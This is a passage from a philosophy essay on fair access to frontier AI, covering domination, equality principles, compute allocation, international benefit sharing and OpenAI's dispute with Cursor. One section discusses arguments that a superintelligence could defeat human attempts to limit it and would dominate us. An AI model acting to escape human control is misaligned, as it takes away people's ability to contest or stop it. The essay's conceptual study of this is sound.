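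The argument can still be adapted by starting with the patients, who need medical care and cannot get it if an attack shuts the hospital down. If only a frontier AI system could prevent that, their basic liberties would depend on it. The evidence does not show that only such a system could. Hospital executives told Becker's that they were working on faster repairs, separated networks and recovery plans. Corewell Health, in Michigan, expects the new capabilities to become widely available and is preparing to withstand and recover from attacks as well as prevent them. Vendors can use the models to find and repair flaws on a hospital's behalf. They will not issue repairs for some old systems, but a hospital that used Mythos to find flaws in those would still need some way to fix or isolate them.

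The patients therefore have a claim to a hospital that is secure enough, however that is achieved. Pettit allows that people may need resources as well as legal protection to exercise their basic liberties, so this claim might include public money for security. It would include access to Mythos only if the hospital could not be made secure enough without it.

**Exposure to attack.** Criminals who lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom interfere with it. Health-ISAC, which shares warnings about attacks across the health sector, expected autonomous tools to spread worldwide by late 2026 and make sophisticated attacks easier, according to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*. CHAI (2026), a nonprofit coalition for AI in healthcare, wrote in August that Mythos-class models shorten the time an attack takes. One member of its working group warned that underserved and poorer communities in particular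 needed a new approach.

A gang that has such a tool and that no authority can stop dominates the hospital, but it does not follow that Anthropic does. A locksmith who discovers that a bent wire opens every lock in town might fix the locks of fifty households and tell nobody else. The other locks are no worse than before, and she has not burgled anyone. She could not explain the trick to the whole town without also explaining it to burglars. But they may soon discover it themselves, so her choice of households affects who will be at risk.

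Health-ISAC made a similar point about access, citing Cobalt Strike, a program that simulates break-ins so that organisations can test their defences. Criminals have used it against hospitals and others since it appeared in 2012, and a joint effort to stop them made real progress only in 2023. Wider access to Mythos could therefore leave a hospital that is now excluded more exposed, even if it gained access too. Because it is exposed, the hospital has a strong claim to protection, stronger than its claim to use Mythos.

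A hospital that wasn't admitted to Glasswing also has a claim to information about flaws in its software. Glasswing partners originally signed confidentiality agreements that could have prevented them from warning a hospital about a flaw they learned of. Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* reports that Anthropic began allowing partners to share their findings in May, after a member of Congress asked it to reconsider. Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality. Hospitals had no part in the agreements, even though the agreements affected what they could learn about their own software. This is a better example of uncontrolled power than the refusal to admit hospitals.

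Help for hospitals can also create new dependence. In October the US government began a six-month pilot in South Carolina that connects rural hospitals with technology companies offering free services (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). Geller (2026), in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, describes small and rural healthcare organisations as among the country's most vulnerable critical infrastructure. The free services may well make these organisations less vulnerable, but a hospital that comes to rely on them will depend on whoever decides what happens after six months.

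The two months that organisations spent lobbying Anthropic for a place are not evidence of domination under Pettit's eyeball test, because he excludes deference that comes from wanting another's affection or patronage. A hospital that flatters Anthropic hoping to get in is seeking patronage, but one that has been admitted and keeps quiet for fear of losing access is closer to the slave with the kindly master.

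### Objections that need no baseline

Lazar's argument avoids the baseline problem. He distinguishes "power to" do things from "power over" other people. Access to AI gives people more power to do things, and he treats its distribution as a question of fairness, like that of other benefits. One agent has power over another if it can significantly affect the other's interests, options or beliefs, including by creating new options. A company that chooses which hospitals may use Mythos has power over those it refuses, even if they lose nothing.

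Lazar thinks that such power faces three objections before we consider its results:

- **Freedom.** The holder can limit what people do, or might do so at will.
- **Social equality.** When only one side has the power, the two sides are unequal, however well the stronger treats the weaker.
- **Collective self-determination.** People should be able to shape the common terms they live by, and decisions by a few executives do not express their will.

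Lazar calls the objections presumptive. Good results may outweigh them, but whoever holds the power can answer them fully only by using it for the right ends, in the right way and with proper authority. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple built the system that contact-tracing apps needed to work well on phones. They chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. Lazar argues that even if they struck the right balance, public health authorities in democratic countries should have made the decision.

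Anthropic's aim of repairing critical software before attackers can exploit it is hard to fault. Its procedure is easier to criticise, since rejected applicants for cyber access have to reapply to the same company. Its authority to judge which hospital or water company matters most is weaker still, because no public decision gave it that role.

Without a baseline, Lazar's objections apply very widely. A charity that chooses which villages will get a well has power over the villages it doesn't choose. Lazar can say that this power is narrower and less concentrated than an AI company's, and therefore needs less justification. His account shows why Anthropic owes the excluded hospital a fair process, but it doesn't show that refusing the hospital access is domination in Pettit's sense.

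### Would a friendly superintelligence be our master?

The holder of power may eventually be the AI system itself. Many people who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, hope to make it friendly to us. The philosopher Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would not protect our freedom:

1. An agent dominates us if it can interfere in our choices without having to follow our interests as we judge them.
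2. Good intentions do not remove this power. We must be able to contest its use and, in the end, stop the agent, as citizens can overthrow a government.
3. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit it.
4. Therefore even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
5. We have strong reason to want to be free of domination, and so to halt research that might create a superintelligence.

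Sparrow compares our position to that of pets, which are free to run and play only as long as their owner allows it. He considers a system that would ask what we want and do it, but it could still stop doing so. A guarantee that the system would never want to harm us doesn't satisfy him either. He holds that we would remain free only if the system's design made it impossible for it to act against our interests. He doubts that we could achieve this, or that a system with such fixed desires would still be a genuine agent. Fixing its motives would also be dangerous if it was wrong about our interests.

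*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024) replies that Sparrow's argument would also give us reason to hope that God does not exist. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in our choices too, and we could neither contest nor overthrow him. Anyone who wants there to be a God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's assumptions. The reply has no force for readers who are content for there to be no God, and even a believer might think it unwise to build another ruler.

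Luck's other argument is secular. He imagines that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy or dominate every alien civilisation that might threaten it. A superintelligence that could never act against our interests would let this happen, while one that could would stop us. The second future is better, even though its superintelligence dominates us. Luck concludes that we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to stop us for the right reasons. He compares this to parenting, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing all parental domination would sacrifice children's more important interest in adequate care and intimacy.

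Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so he has not shown that it would leave us free. He argues that the domination might be worth it. A republican can agree that someone should be able to prevent an atrocity, since the law already restrains individuals in this way, but will want whoever holds that power to be accountable to others. In Luck's story nobody can hold the superintelligence to account, so we would have to rely on it to judge correctly. Luck himself is not particularly confident that it would be the right kind of agent to trust with this power.

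Sparrow's third premise does not describe the AI systems that companies sold in 2026. Anthropic was able to shut off two of its strongest models for every customer in one evening. As long as people can shut a system off, the power that needs checking is that of the people who control it. A company that promises to grant and withdraw access only for good reasons is asking for the kind of trust that Luck would place in his superintelligence, although a company, unlike a superintelligence, can be held to account in court.

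### What non-domination requires

Hamilton borrows three ways to reduce domination from an early essay by Pettit. We can protect the weaker party, regulate how the stronger party uses its resources, or give the weaker party resources of its own. Wider access to AI is an example of the third, but protection and regulation may reduce domination as much.

Users need to be able to leave a provider, which requires a comparable alternative, a way to take their data and working methods with them, and enough notice to move. The right to leave does not help a hospital that was never given access or a researcher whom every provider has refused.

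People also need to be able to appeal a company's decisions to someone outside it. A co-written chapter of Maas's thesis argues that consultation is not enough, because a company that can choose whom to invite and drop them when it likes has given up no power. It is like a dictator who asks his subjects for advice. The chapter proposes that the law require companies to have an independent person check whom they consult and what they do with the answers. The people consulted could then object if they thought the company had ignored them. Under a similar rule for access to AI, a hospital denied access could see the reasons and ask an outside reviewer to reconsider.

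Control over the power to revoke access matters most, because people grow more dependent on a system as they build their work around it. Anthropic's right to withdraw cyber access at its own discretion does not meet this standard, however carefully it is used. A company that discovers criminals using its model may have to cut them off at once, but a reviewer could still examine the decision afterwards and restore access if it was mistaken. Governments that order a shutdown should face the same kind of review.

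None of this requires everyone to hold or use the same system, just as Pettit's eyeball test doesn't require every citizen to own a private plane. Pettit's condition that everyone must be able to exercise a basic liberty together is another reason not to require it. Everyone can use AI to defend their own computers without making anyone else less secure, but if everyone held a model that could break into hospitals, many people would gain a power to interfere with others, like Gaus's general with his missiles.

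The conclusion would change if a gap in capability became so large that the weaker party could no longer enforce its rights. Appeals and treaties give little protection against a company that can ignore the court or a country that nobody can resist. A republican would then have reason to reduce the gap itself, either by giving the weaker party more capability or by limiting how much the stronger party may hold.

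## Equality: fair shares, enough for everyone, equal standing

Republicans object to a gap in access when it puts one party in another's power. Egalitarians may object even when nobody can interfere with anyone, either because some people have much less than others or because some have too little. These two egalitarian objections call for different ways of sharing out AI.

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) uses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family could move to a city, where the handicapped child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the handicapped child would from the city, but Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the child who is worse off. Parfit points out that this view could rest on the belief that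 it is bad if some people are worse off than others, or on the belief that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, however well off other people are.

### Six principles and what they imply for access

Strict egalitarians want people to be equally well off. Parfit calls them telic if they think inequality is bad in itself, and deontic if they object to it only because it is unjust. Suppose a storm cuts an island's internet cable and the islanders lose their AI tools for a month. A telic egalitarian thinks it is bad that they are worse off than people on the mainland, while a deontic egalitarian sees no injustice unless somebody could have repaired the cable sooner. Giving everyone the same number of tokens would not make them equally well off, since a software engineer can do far more with a million tokens than someone with a slow phone and no training.

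The political philosopher John Rawls allowed inequalities on two conditions, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes. The first is that positions must be open to all under "fair equality of opportunity", which for Rawls meant that equally talented and motivated people have the same prospects whatever family they come from. If applicants to a law school need a frontier model to compete and only rich families can pay for one, this condition fails. The second, the difference principle, is that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. This principle would allow a company to charge high prices for its best model if no other arrangement would do more for the least advantaged.

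Rawls wrote these principles for the basic structure of society, and scholars disagree about whether private companies belong to it. Some include only institutions that can coerce people. On that reading, the principles apply to the laws Anthropic operates under, but not to its choice of customers. Others include institutions that affect people's lives deeply enough, which could bring an AI company under the principles.

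Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. Unlike Rawls, they let a large gain for better-off people outweigh a small loss for the worst off. They would favour giving a model to a clinic without specialists rather than to a hospital with ten, unless the hospital could do much more with it.

Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1987 essay that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and that once everyone does, it does not matter if some have more. Defenders of this view, called sufficiency, have to say how much is enough. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) cite a definition that allows the threshold to be either a poverty line or the conditions of a minimally decent life. They also argue that what people can claim as a human right depends partly on the technology of their time. A free chatbot may be enough today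 but too little in ten years if schools and courts come to assume that everyone has something better.

For relational egalitarians, distribution matters mainly through its effect on how people treat one another. Elizabeth Anderson, who gave the view its best-known statement in 1999, argued that equality aims to end oppression and let people live together as equals, and that compensating them for bad luck distracts from this. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recall Adam Smith's remark that an eighteenth-century labourer needed a linen shirt and leather shoes to appear in public without shame, and suggest that people now need some technologies for the same reason. A relational egalitarian might not mind that a bank has a stronger model than its customers, but would object if the bank answered customers who had AI agents at once and left everyone else to plead on the phone.

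Michael Walzer proposed in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods should have different rules, so that medical care goes to the sick and public office to the qualified. One person may have more money than another, provided the money does not also buy better justice, health or political influence. By this standard, wealth or friends in government should not be enough to secure access to AI, and access should not be enough to win lawsuits or elections. The second condition is hard to meet because a general-purpose model is useful in nearly every sphere. Lawmakers can limit the use of AI to gain an advantage in courts and elections, or they can share AI more evenly so that the advantage is smaller.

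### An invented example

Imagine three groups of equal size and three ways of giving them access to a frontier model. The numbers are invented. They measure how well off each group's members end up, rather than how many tokens they get, because Parfit's comparison works only if each extra unit is an equal benefit whoever receives it.

| | Sale | Reserve | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies and their staff | 100 | 64 | 25 |
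| Small firms and their staff | 49 | 49 | 25 |
| Households with poor connections | 9 | 36 | 25 |
| Total | 158 | 149 | 75 |

Under Sale, the developer serves whoever pays most. Under Reserve, it sets aside some of its computing power for the households and pays for their training and better connections. Under Cap, nobody may gain more from the model than anyone else. The developer then earns so little that it builds few data centres, and even the households get less than under Reserve.

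| What matters | Ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The greatest total | Sale, Reserve, Cap | 158, 149 and 75 |
| Strict equality | Cap, Reserve, Sale | The gaps between top and bottom are 0, 28 and 91 |
| Difference principle | Reserve, Cap, Sale | The worst-off group gets 36, 25 and 9 |
| Priority | Reserve, Sale, Cap | The weighted totals are 21, 20 and 15 |
| Sufficiency, with the line at 20 | Reserve and Cap tie, then Sale | Only Sale leaves a group below the line |

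The priority row adds up the square roots of the numbers, so raising someone from 9 to 16 counts as much as raising someone else from 36 to 49. Giving the worst off much less extra weight would put Sale first, and giving them far more would put Cap above Sale. The priority principle does not settle how much extra weight they should get, so prioritarians have to decide.

We would need more facts than the table gives to apply the other principles. For fair equality of opportunity, we would have to know whether a child from one of the households could get a job at one of the large companies. A relational egalitarian would ask whether the households can claim their reserved share as a right or have to beg for it each year. Walzer would want to know what else the companies can get with their 100.

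### Levelling down and the advantage of being ahead

Moving from Reserve to Cap produces perfect equality but makes every group worse off, including the households, which fall from 36 to 25. Brown (2003) explains in *Giving Up Levelling Down* that anyone who thinks equality is good in itself has to find some value in this change, even if they deny that such a change could ever be an improvement overall. The levelling-down objection, which many people accept, is that the change has no value at all because it helps nobody.

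Most egalitarians can accept this because they also care about how well off people are. Parfit calls them pluralists. In one of his examples, they would rather have half of a population at a welfare level of 199 and half at 200 than everyone at 150, because the loss of equality is tiny and the gain in welfare is large. But they would prefer everyone at 150 to half at 101 and half at 200. Between these extremes, Parfit notes, they have to rely on judgement, because there is no formula for how much welfare a given amount of equality is worth.

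Another reply is that levelling down sometimes does help people. *More on Positional Goods* (Brighouse 2004) summarises a paper Harry Brighouse wrote with Adam Swift about goods whose value to their owner depends on how much of them other people have. Suppose a landlord and a tenant go to court with equally good cases, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If only the landlord has a frontier model to search the case law and draft arguments, the tenant's chance might drop to 30%. Taking the model away from the landlord would bring it back to 50%. Giving the tenant the same model would also do that, but then both sides would be paying for a tool that improves neither side's original chances.

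The same effect can change the ranking in the invented example. Suppose that under Reserve the large companies use their better AI to win lawsuits and trades against the households, taking 15 units from them. The companies now have 79 units and the households have 21, less than the 25 they would have under Cap. The difference principle now favours Cap, even without assuming that equality is good in itself. The priority ranking does not change, because the 4 units the households would gain under Cap are too few to make up for the other groups' losses.

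The reasoning behind this reply, as Freiman (2014) states it in *Priority and Position*, is that anyone who cares how well individual lives go has a reason to equalise shares of a positional good. The philosopher Devon Cass also reports it as an answer to those who prefer priority or sufficiency to equality. Freiman doubts, however, that education and wealth are positional in the way the argument needs. Whether AI is positional depends on how it is used. A model that diagnoses a rare disease helps the patient just as much if everyone else has the model too. But a trading model that reacts a millisecond before its rivals is worth little once they are as fast. AI for cyber-attacks is also positional, since a tool that finds a software flaw is of little use to an attacker if the software's owner has already found and fixed it.

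Brighouse and Swift acknowledge that many goods have both kinds of value, and unequal shares can leave people worse off in one respect but better off overall. With a general-purpose technology, this is a good reason to limit the contest rather than the technology. A court can restrict the length of filings or give both sides the same research tool. A stock exchange can match orders once a second, which makes a millisecond's lead worthless. In the example, a rule that stopped the companies from profiting in this way would return the households to 36, more than Cap would give them.

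### Sharing out scarce computing

Leicht argues in *Cut Off*, a 2026 essay on AI policy, that frontier AI differs from ordinary software because each request occupies chips that could be serving somebody else. Giving some people more access can therefore leave less for others, and he describes developers cutting back their offerings because they have too few chips. The cost of any given level of ability falls quickly, but the best models have become more expensive to run. A hospital can expect this year's model to be cheap next year, but that will help little if attackers are using its successor by then.

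Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing to spare this month. Fifty hospitals want the developer to search their software for flaws. A full search takes 100 units, and half a search is useless.

An equal allotment gives each hospital 20 units, and no hospital can finish. Its one great advantage is that nobody can suspect favouritism. Parfit suggests that this may be why equal division seems the natural default, so that any departure from it needs a reason. Equal division works much better for goods that people can use in small amounts, such as questions to a chatbot. If users could sell what they did not need, poor users would at least be paid for the access they gave up, though the largest buyers might still end up with most of it.

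A lottery would let ten hospitals finish. Parfit mentions lotteries as a fair procedure for goods that cannot be divided, because everyone gets an equal chance. But an equal chance gives no extra weight to hospitals with more patients or weaker defences. The organiser could give those hospitals more tickets, and even the hospital with the weakest claim would still have some chance. This fits a view of fairness that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote from the philosopher John Broome, on which stronger claims require more satisfaction but "weaker claims require some satisfaction".

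Selling to the highest bidder is quick, and the revenue can pay for more chips. It also makes buyers think about whether they need the computing. But a hospital's bid depends on how much money it has as well as how much it would benefit, and a hospital with thin margins may need the search most. Leicht expects many governments and European businesses to be outbid. Subsidies can correct for this, as Anthropic's credits did for its first partners, but whoever hands out the subsidies then decides who can afford to bid.

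Allocating computing by queue favors applicants who hear about the offer first and have staff to fill in the forms, even though wealth is not officially a criterion. If the seller can let people jump ahead, it also favors those who lobby. Allocating by need would send the computing where it does the most good, provided somebody can measure need honestly. But every applicant has a reason to exaggerate, and whoever judges the applications gains the kind of discretion that republicans worry about.

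The hospitals might do better to stop competing. If all fifty run the same ten programs, the developer can search each program once and send everyone the repairs. Under the original plan, nine-tenths of the computing would have gone to duplicate work for some hospitals while others got nothing. Sharing results this way is possible only where users need the same thing, so it doesn't help a hospital whose old software nobody else runs.

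More data centres would ease the shortage, and Leicht wants many more. He presents chips installed this year as a way to make access more equal in three years, so companies will have to choose among users until then.

### What people choose when they do not know their position

Rawls also proposed that people choose between principles by imagining that they are picking rules for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not. He predicted that they would protect the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would instead maximise the overall return, since each of them could turn out to be anyone.

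Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea in five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four in a game about harvesting trees. The other three players were really computer programs. Some fields had many more trees than others, and participants believed that a bigger harvest would earn them a bigger bonus. Each participant chose one of two rules for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields, or it could help those who started at a disadvantage. One comparison was between participants who chose before learning which field they had and those who chose afterwards.

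People behind the veil were more likely to tell the AI to help the disadvantaged. In the first study, of 239 people, their odds of doing so were 9.3 times as high, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 37.6. In two larger studies, of 890 and 891 people, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. In the second of these, participants moved an avatar around a field in real time. The effect also appeared in a fourth study, which told people that the other players were bots. It disappeared in the fifth, which labelled the two rules "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them, and showed only charts of the results.

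The team then assigned participants to a new field and asked which rule they would choose for another, hypothetical round. For some, their first choice would now cost them money. Within this group in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their field. For people who had chosen the largest total harvest, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%. Mentions of fairness in participants' explanations predicted their choices far better than their attitude to risk did.

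These results count against the cynical explanation that people behind a veil help the worst off only because they fear being among them. But in the study with bots, participants still favoured the disadvantaged players when they knew nobody would be treated unfairly, so some may have been following a habit or responding to the wording.

A choice made behind a veil can show that a rule appeals to people who have no stake in it. If most of them choose to help the worst off, a large company that demands priority needs a better argument than its own advantage. But as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge, such evidence cannot settle a moral question, so it cannot show that the rule is correct. Their participants chose between only two rules, neither of which was an equal share or a guaranteed minimum, and in the three main studies all of them lived in the United Kingdom. They also had no reason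 to think that anyone owned the AI. Someone who believes that a developer may do as it likes with its own system would object that the game assumed the most important point, that the AI's help was the group's to divide.

### Do the claims cross borders?

Parfit imagines a world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, in which half of humanity has a level of well-being of 100, the other half has 200, and neither half knows the other exists. A telic egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad wherever it occurs, can say it would be better if everyone were at 140. People who see nothing wrong with the divided world may object to inequality only when it comes from unjust treatment or has bad effects, such as putting some people in the power of others.

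But countries today trade, share networks and are harmed by one another's accidents, so deontic egalitarians can object to inequality between them too. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh go further and argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from transformative technology. They begin with the obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlen family of London invented in the early 1600s and kept secret for more than three generations to protect their business. The instrument could have saved mothers and babies who died in that time. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

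They offer five arguments for this entitlement:

- **Human rights.** People may claim a technology when they need it for health, education or another basic good.
- **Beneficence.** Developers can do enormous good at a cost that is small compared with the benefit.
- **Luck of birth.** Life chances depend heavily on where someone is born. A child in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one in a high-income country.
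- **Shared knowledge.** AI draws on centuries of science and on the work, data and taxes of people all over the world, who are owed something in return.
- **Unfair institutions.** The rules of the world economy are coercive and often unjust, and those who profit from them should help to put this right.

The argument from human rights is the hardest to dismiss, but it gives people no further claim once their basic needs are met. It is also weaker for AI than for medicine, since Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary to secure anyone's rights. The other arguments can support claims beyond basic needs, but they are easier to dispute. For example, a critic can accept that the lottery of birth is unfair but deny that a software company has a duty to correct it.

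The entitlement is to benefit from the technology, which people can do without using it. A patient in Malawi benefits, for example, by taking a drug that researchers designed with Mythos 5. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some dangerous knowledge may have to stay restricted, and want its holders to provide the benefits as services. They also insist that a theoretical opportunity to benefit is not enough, which matters because two billion people have no internet access. They don't say how much each person is owed, except that it must be significant. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the duties he describes would apply to his employer.

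### Sharing an enormous surplus

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask what would be fair if AI became far more capable than people and made the world vastly richer. They look for aims that people with very different politics could accept.

The first aim is universal benefit. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the danger if somebody built a superintelligence, so she should also share the gains if it goes well. This argument doesn't depend on her being poor or on anyone having treated her country unjustly. It resembles the ordinary idea that people who impose a risk on others should compensate them, though she would still have no say in whether to take the risk.

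They call their second aim epsilon-magnanimity, after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it would pay every person $40,000 a year. A single state might become so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everyone an excellent life. Whether it gave anything would then matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. This is close to Frankfurt's view, because it sets a minimum for everyone without limiting inequality above it. A relational egalitarian would worry that billions of people would depend on one government's generosity.

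Continuity, their third aim, means avoiding large and unnecessary shifts in who has wealth and power. It would protect people against a sudden concentration of either, but it also preserves present inequalities, so a poor country has less reason to want it than a rich one.

Bostrom and colleagues support these aims with a real-life version of Rawls's veil of ignorance. As long as nobody knows who will build the decisive system, everyone has reason to agree in advance to share the gains, much as people insure their houses before they know whose will burn. They also have reason to agree to share power, because most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's. The argument weakens as the leaders become known. By 2026 a handful of American companies had the strongest models, and they and their government had less reason to make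 such an agreement than they would have had ten years earlier.

### Markets, sites and guaranteed access

AI may also spread without any agreement. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish benefits that reach countries passively through markets from those shared deliberately. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) write in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that most countries already had access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that deliberate sharing may prove redundant if this continues. But a chatbot is of little use without electricity, an internet connection and a device. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, warn that on the current path billions of people, especially in poorer countries, may be unable to make meaningful use of AI's benefits.

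Dennis and colleagues describe three things that richer countries could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips and training; access to finished systems; and money. The choice depends on which kind of equality matters most. Money is the most direct way to bring poor people up to a minimum, but it doesn't help a country build or regulate AI for itself, which matters more for equal standing. Shared access falls in between, because it can be very useful but the supplier can withdraw it.

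Leicht doubts that markets will keep the best systems widely available, because developers fear misuse and copying by rivals, they don't have enough chips, and the US government is playing a larger role in deciding who gets access. He expects each new model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that pass strict checks. Most other people would get only limited products until the next model was already on its way.

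The June shutdown and the vetting of users for cyber capabilities support part of this, but OpenAI planned to bring GPT-6 Astra to paying subscribers far sooner than Leicht's sequence suggests. So far, the long delays have mostly affected dangerous capabilities, while other uses have spread quickly wherever people could pay.

He proposes that American allies offer companies cheap energy and favourable terms for data centres in return for contracts that guarantee access to the companies' best models. If a company breaks its contract, the country can cut off the power and leave an expensive data centre idle. If the US government orders the company to break the contract, the company therefore has a strong reason to lobby against the order.

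The threat to cut the power works best as a deterrent. Carrying it out might shut down services the country's own hospitals relied on, and lobbying takes time, whereas the June directive took effect in an evening. Leicht himself notes that the Trump administration likes to bundle issues, for instance by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock over trade. Walzer's rule is aimed at this kind of conversion of one advantage into another, but the host country would be doing the same with its energy. The bargain is also open only to countries with electricity and land to offer. Norway could probably strike a good one and Malawi could not, so as a principle of fairness it favours countries that already have something to sell.

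### The nuclear bargain as a model

A treaty could include countries that have less to offer. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In exchange, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed members to sharing it. The five states that had tested weapons before 1967 could keep them for the time being but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

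Dennis and colleagues discuss a similar "grand bargain" for AI, modelled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. Members would share in the benefits of AI in return for committing to develop it safely and keep high-risk models away from non-members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats shared benefits as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. It also describes a scheme in which states that want certification must restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A poor country might then join because it could not afford to stay out, and the agreement would not really be between equals.

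The comparison with nuclear power helps least in deciding what to share. Inspectors can tell fuel for a power station from material for a bomb, but the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 run on the same weights, so giving a country those weights would effectively give it both models. Selling access to a model with safeguards is safer, but the seller could cut off access, as an electricity exporter can cut off power. Dennis and colleagues also cite research suggesting that sharing technology that narrows the gap between rivals may encourage a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have given up. Sharing profits instead would reduce this risk but do less for the recipient country's independence.

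The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to have them, which relational egalitarians have an obvious reason to dislike. The treaty also includes a promise of disarmament, which would remove the inequality by leveling down. Leveling down suits nuclear weapons well, since much of their value to a state lies in others not having them, and everyone might be safer if nobody had any. But more than fifty years after the treaty came into force, all five states still have theirs. Countries that are asked to give up building the most capable AI could reasonably demand limits on those who already have it, with deadlines and inspections.

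## Ownership, and the duty to serve without discrimination

Egalitarians ask how society should divide the benefits of AI, but defenders of strong property rights deny that society has the right to divide them. In their view, OpenAI may choose its customers because it built its models, and anyone it turns away loses nothing that belonged to them. An older legal tradition holds that some businesses, such as railways and telephone companies, must serve everyone on fair terms. A dispute over a coding tool in the second half of 2026 shows where the two traditions disagree.

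### OpenAI's break with Cursor

Cursor is a program that software developers use to write code with AI. It became popular partly because users could choose among models from competing companies. In June SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The deal therefore gives Cursor an owner that competes with the companies supplying its models.

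The sale closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models, including the forthcoming Astra, before then. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

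Cursor co-founder Michael Truell replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, and added Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement strengthened the protections on how SpaceX and its users could use the models and their outputs, and that OpenAI said technical progress by both teams had made it possible. The companies disclosed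 neither the details of the protections nor the financial terms. The cutoff never took effect, so how each doctrine would have judged it remains hypothetical.

### The builder's right to choose

*Anarchy, State and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) contains the best-known philosophical defence of OpenAI's position. On Nozick's entitlement theory, people justly own what they acquired fairly in the first place, what a rightful owner freely transferred to them, and what they received to put right an earlier injustice. Whether a holding is just depends only on this history, so it is not unjust merely because it is much larger than other people's.

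The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* reconstructs Nozick's most famous argument, which begins with whatever distribution of money the reader thinks is fair. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. He now has $250,000, and the distribution is no longer the one the reader chose. But the fans were entitled to their money and spent it freely, so Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust. OpenAI can make a similar argument about its investors, its subscribers and the engineers it paid.

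Freedom of contract supports the same conclusion. Each side may choose whom to deal with and on what terms, as long as it keeps its promises. Cursor had accepted the cancellation clause, and SpaceX could have examined it before spending $60 billion. On this view, OpenAI's mistrust didn't have to be reasonable. OpenAI could have dropped Cursor simply because it disliked Musk, provided it gave the notice it owed.

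The economic argument for letting developers refuse competitors does not depend on natural rights. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which the developer has to earn back before it can pay for the next one. A competitor that buys access and trains its own model on the answers gets part of the result without paying for the research. A right to refuse competitors protects the investment. But OpenAI also earns money by selling to Cursor, so the argument is strongest when the competitor would copy the model. A company that could serve its rivals while preventing copying would need another reason to turn them away.

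### When ownership leaves others worse off

Nozick adapted a limit on ownership from John Locke. Nobody may turn an unowned thing into permanent private property if this makes people who can no longer use it worse off, unless the new owner compensates them. A traveller may not claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The limit still applies after someone has acquired property. If a man owns one water hole among many and the others dry up, he may no longer charge whatever he likes, even though the drought was not his fault.

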